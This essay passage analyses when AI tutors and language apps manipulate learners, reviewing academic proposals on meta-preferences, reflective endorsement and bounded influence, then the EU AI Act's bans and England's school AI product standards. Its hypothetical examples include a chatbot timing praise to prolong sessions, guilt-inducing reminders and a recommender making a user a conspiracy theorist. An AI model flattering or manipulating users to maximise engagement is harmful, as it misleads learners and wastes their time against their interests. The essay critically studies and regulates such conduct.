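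Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that software which orders maths exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and would be useless if it didn't change them.

### A reminder, a problem and some praise

A language app might tell a learner who skipped a day that they let their study partner down, because such messages have led to more completed lessons. A vocabulary tutor might offer an easier word when a learner seems likely to quit, as AI-Tutor does. A chatbot might praise a student's last answer when the student's replies slow down, because students praised at that moment tend to stay longer.

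| | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt-inducing reminder | Yes, if the reward counts completed lessons | Partly | Low | Small each time, but may build up |
| Problem at the right difficulty | Yes, if staying leads to more reward | Yes | High | Usually none |
| Praise timed to prolong a session | Yes, if longer sessions raise the reward | Yes | High | Lost time and misleading feedback |

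The reminder shows only partial intent. A bandit algorithm like Duolingo's tends to send messages that have led to lessons, so it roughly meets the test for intending the lesson. But it doesn't represent guilt, so it can't intend to cause any. The person who wrote the message may well have intended the guilt, and Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for what their systems do.

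Judged by intent and covertness, the easier word is more manipulative than the reminder, since few learners know why the app chose the word. Yet most people would object more to the reminder, because adjusting difficulty is an ordinary part of teaching. Such adjustment becomes harmful mainly if the tutor keeps learners comfortable for months without teaching them anything.

The praise can mislead the student even if the answer was good. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps another person off a plane by mentioning real recent crashes. Similarly, the student takes the praise as information about the answer, although its timing depended on whether the student was about to leave.

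### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They describe influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. The guilt-inducing reminder fits neither description well. The learner can see it and may resent it, but can also ignore it, whereas coercion, as they describe it, leaves a person only one acceptable choice.

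In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) hold that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and understand how it works. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) call guilt trips a classic example of this, though they accept that covertness is a useful warning sign of manipulation.

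The best argument for counting only covert influence as manipulation is that people can't consent to influence they can't see, or easily resist it, whereas they can switch off a reminder. But this requirement gives poor results for tutors, because under it the reminder can't be manipulative, while an easier word chosen without the learner's knowledge might be. A more useful test is whether learners would accept a technique once someone explained it to them. An app could explain its easier words without making them any less helpful. Praise would probably lose much of its effect if students knew that it came whenever they were about to leave, which suggests that it works through a misunderstanding. A reminder might work even on learners who fully understood it, and they could still object to it.

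### Endorsing a change in oneself

Ashton and Franklin argue that designers can't distinguish welcome influence from manipulation without knowing people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. People also have preferences about what they will like in future. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on mushroom dishes.

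People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Ashton and Franklin call preference-change preferences. A learner may want to become someone who enjoys Spanish but not want an app to shame them into it. Franklin and colleagues argue that a good result doesn't justify every method. On the account they describe, changes people bring about in themselves through learning are acceptable, but addiction induced by someone else is not.

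Hadi Mogavi and colleagues found that some Duolingo users kept competing in the leagues but wanted an option to turn them off. These users may have cared about their ranking and wished they didn't. A log of completed lessons would look the same for them as for users who were happy to compete.

A company could ask learners what they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking people before showing them something likely to change their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. A language app could ask learners each Sunday how much they want to practise that week and which kinds of reminder they accept, then stop sending reminders once they reach their target.

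Companies that earn money from engagement have a reason not to ask learners about their meta-preferences, or to ignore the answers. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could change those meta-preferences. For example, a learner might come to approve of caring about rank after a year in the leagues. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a learner's vague wish to like grammar wouldn't justify hours of grammar they hate.

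### Children, willing adults and late approval

A seven-year-old may have no view on whether to learn to like fractions. Parents and schools decide for the child, and few people object. Adults' approval protects the child less when it comes to the method, because a parent who wants good marks may welcome a reminder that makes the child anxious. Kanwal and Tran cite research finding that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, so leagues and badges may work best on people who are still deciding who they want to be. This is a good reason to restrict some methods for children even when adults endorse the goal.

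Children can also say which methods they dislike. Davies (2026) reports in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the British government's latest standards for AI in schools reflect what students said in a consultation.

Adults can ask to be pressured, and Carroll and colleagues accept that someone could meaningfully consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender to get them to learn more maths. But people often plan to do something tedious and then change their minds. An adult who asks an app on Sunday to nag them may resent the nagging on Wednesday. If the app always stops when they object, the request was pointless, but if it never does, they have no way to stop it. One compromise is to let people cancel with a day's delay. Their consent should also be specific, because someone who accepted "reminders" when installing an app didn't agree to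 receive whichever message an algorithm picks as hardest for them to ignore.

A pupil who resists at the time and is grateful years later is a harder case. Kanwal and Tran propose a condition called reflective endorsement:

$$D(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon$$

Here τ is everything that happened during the interaction, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D is how dissatisfied the person is when looking back. The system must not cause more dissatisfaction than the tolerance ε. Piano lessons would pass this test if a pupil who hated practising scales at eight loves playing at eighteen, but they might have failed it when the same pupil was twelve, so the result depends on when the pupil looks back.

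Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist, would also pass, because he approves of the change by the end. Kanwal and Tran handle such cases with a separate condition that a system must not make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate. That condition would exclude Bob's recommender, but it might not exclude an app that taught a child to love collecting points.

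Later approval is more convincing when the person already wanted to change. An adult who finds opera dull but takes a course to learn to enjoy it is like the author who would like to like mushrooms. If the course succeeds, the adult gets the change they asked for. A pupil whose parents chose the lessons has not given permission for that kind of change. Some experiences also change people's meta-preferences, meaning what they want to want, so the pupil's later gratitude may itself be a result of the lessons.

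That gratitude is better evidence if it lasts long after the lessons stop and the pupil understands how the teacher or software influenced them. Researchers would also need to survey people who gave up. Adult pianists may be glad that someone made them practise, but a survey of pianists leaves out everyone who was put off music by the same lessons.

### Limiting influence against a baseline

Kanwal and Tran also propose a limit on how far a system may shift people's preferences from what they would have been otherwise. They call this bounded influence. In slightly simplified notation, the gap at time t is

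$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

and the system must satisfy two limits:

$$\sum_t \Delta(t) \leq B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \leq \delta \ \text{ for every } t$$

The first expectation is the person's average preferences at time t with the tutor, and the second is their average preferences under a baseline, such as having no tutor. The function d measures the distance between the two. B caps the total influence over the whole period, and δ caps the gap at any one time. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so even a slow change would eventually reach the cap.

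The baseline matters a great deal when the aim is to awaken an interest. In this invented example, a pupil's interest in geometry starts at 3 out of 10. Without a tutor it stays at 3, and with a good human tutor it rises to 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 over four weeks. The budget B is 4, and the example ignores δ.

| Software tutor | Interest in weeks 1 to 4 | Total gap from no tutor | Total gap from human tutor |
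|---|---|---|---|
| Awakens an interest | 3.5, 4, 5, 6 | 6.5 (too much) | 1.5 (allowed) |
| Slowly bores the pupil | 2.8, 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 | 2.0 (allowed) | 7.0 (too much) |

If the baseline is having no tutor, the limit forbids the inspiring software and allows the boring one, because distance from the baseline doesn't show whether a change is for the better. Using a human tutor as the baseline reverses both results. Kanwal and Tran suggest this comparison for education, which seems right, but someone still has to choose the tutor. If the chosen tutor motivated pupils through fear of failure, the limit would allow software to do the same.

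Averages can also hide large effects. A tutor that was equally likely to make a pupil love geometry or hate it might leave the expected level of interest unchanged, and so use none of the budget. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point and leave open the measure of distance, the baseline and the size of the budget. In a school, the limit might work best as an alarm that prompts a teacher to find out why a pupil's interests have changed so much.

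### What EU law bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) has banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Three of the bans are especially relevant to tutors.

One concerns subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if a technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or does distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

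Another ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but it doesn't require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. That makes it the more natural rule for apps that pressure children.

The European Commission's *Recital 29* page, which officially explains these bans, includes techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so EU law doesn't require manipulation to be hidden. A company also doesn't have to intend significant harm, and the harm can build up over time. But common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, don't count as harmful manipulation in themselves.

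A single guilt-inducing reminder almost certainly wouldn't cause enough harm to be banned under the EU AI Act, but an app that used children's fear of losing a streak to keep them up night after night might. Authorities have to assess each case separately, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so it is unclear how much harm would be enough.

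Both bans refer to distorted behaviour but not to distorted preferences. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman criticised a 2023 draft for the same omission, because a change in preferences may affect behaviour only much later. Article 5 still contains the wording they objected to. If a tutor left a ten-year-old dreading maths, the main harm might come at eighteen, when the student avoided every degree that required it. It would be very hard to trace that decision back to the tutor.

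The third ban prohibits AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies even without evidence that the system manipulated or harmed anyone. A school tutor that watched pupils' faces for boredom and responded with a game would probably break the rule even if the pupils learned more. The ban prevents a tutoring system from using pupils' emotions to time its praise or pressure, but it also withholds information that good teachers use all the time.

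The Act also imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes education. They apply only to certain uses in education, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes, so not every tutor is high-risk.

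### What England expects of AI in schools

The UK's Department for Education has published product safety standards for England, *Generative AI*, last updated on 19 January 2026. They are guidance for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges, so they have less legal force than the EU bans, but they are much more specific about teaching.

Under the standards on manipulation, products should not flatter users, deceive them or show unjustified confidence. They should not tell pupils that their peers have already finished a task, threaten them with a loss, or use guilt or fear to motivate them. The reminder about the study partner would clearly break these standards, however little harm it did. Low-stakes rewards such as completion badges are acceptable if they are transparent and have an educational purpose. Rewards tied to social status are not acceptable, which would probably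 rule out a Duolingo-style league.

Under the standards on prolonged use, companies should not design interactions "to prolong use, for increased engagement or revenue". Products should not keep asking questions without a clear teaching purpose, or change how they respond when a learner tries to end a conversation. They should suggest breaks and have a time limit that pupils can't bypass, although a teacher can override it if they record a reason.

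To support cognitive development, products should begin with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also detect when pupils hand their thinking over to the software, for example by pasting in an answer, and report this to teachers. In the *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister said this was because pupils learn when they make a genuine effort before receiving help.

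The Turkish trial supports this concern. But GPT Tutor, which withheld answers, did not raise exam scores in that trial, so the standard may prevent harm without improving learning. The standard also discourages products from showing complete worked examples by default, though these can help beginners. Companies will also have to decide what counts as a genuine attempt, since students who game the system submit answers too.

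The table shows what each rule mainly restricts.

| Rule | Main target | Is harm required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Technique and harm together | Yes, actual or likely |
| EU ban on exploiting age | Technique and harm together | Yes, actual or likely |
| EU ban on inferring emotions in education | Technique | No |
| EU high-risk duties | How companies build and supervise the system | No |
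| English standards on manipulation | Technique | No |
| English standards on prolonged use | Objective, with a cap on time | No |
| English standards on cognitive development | Technique, to prevent a harm | No |

Article 5 also uses the word "objective", but to mean the aim of distorting behaviour. The effect of distorting behaviour is enough even without that aim, so an authority wouldn't need to know what number a company's algorithm maximises.

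Davies suspects that many of the tools schools are using or considering don't yet meet the English standards. Even a company that wants to comply may find the rule on prolonged use hard to interpret. A tutor that times its praise to keep pupils using it would break the rule. A tutor trained on test scores might learn the same timing because pupils learn more in longer sessions, and its maker could argue that engagement was never the aim. The time limit would still prevent both tutors from keeping a pupil working indefinitely.
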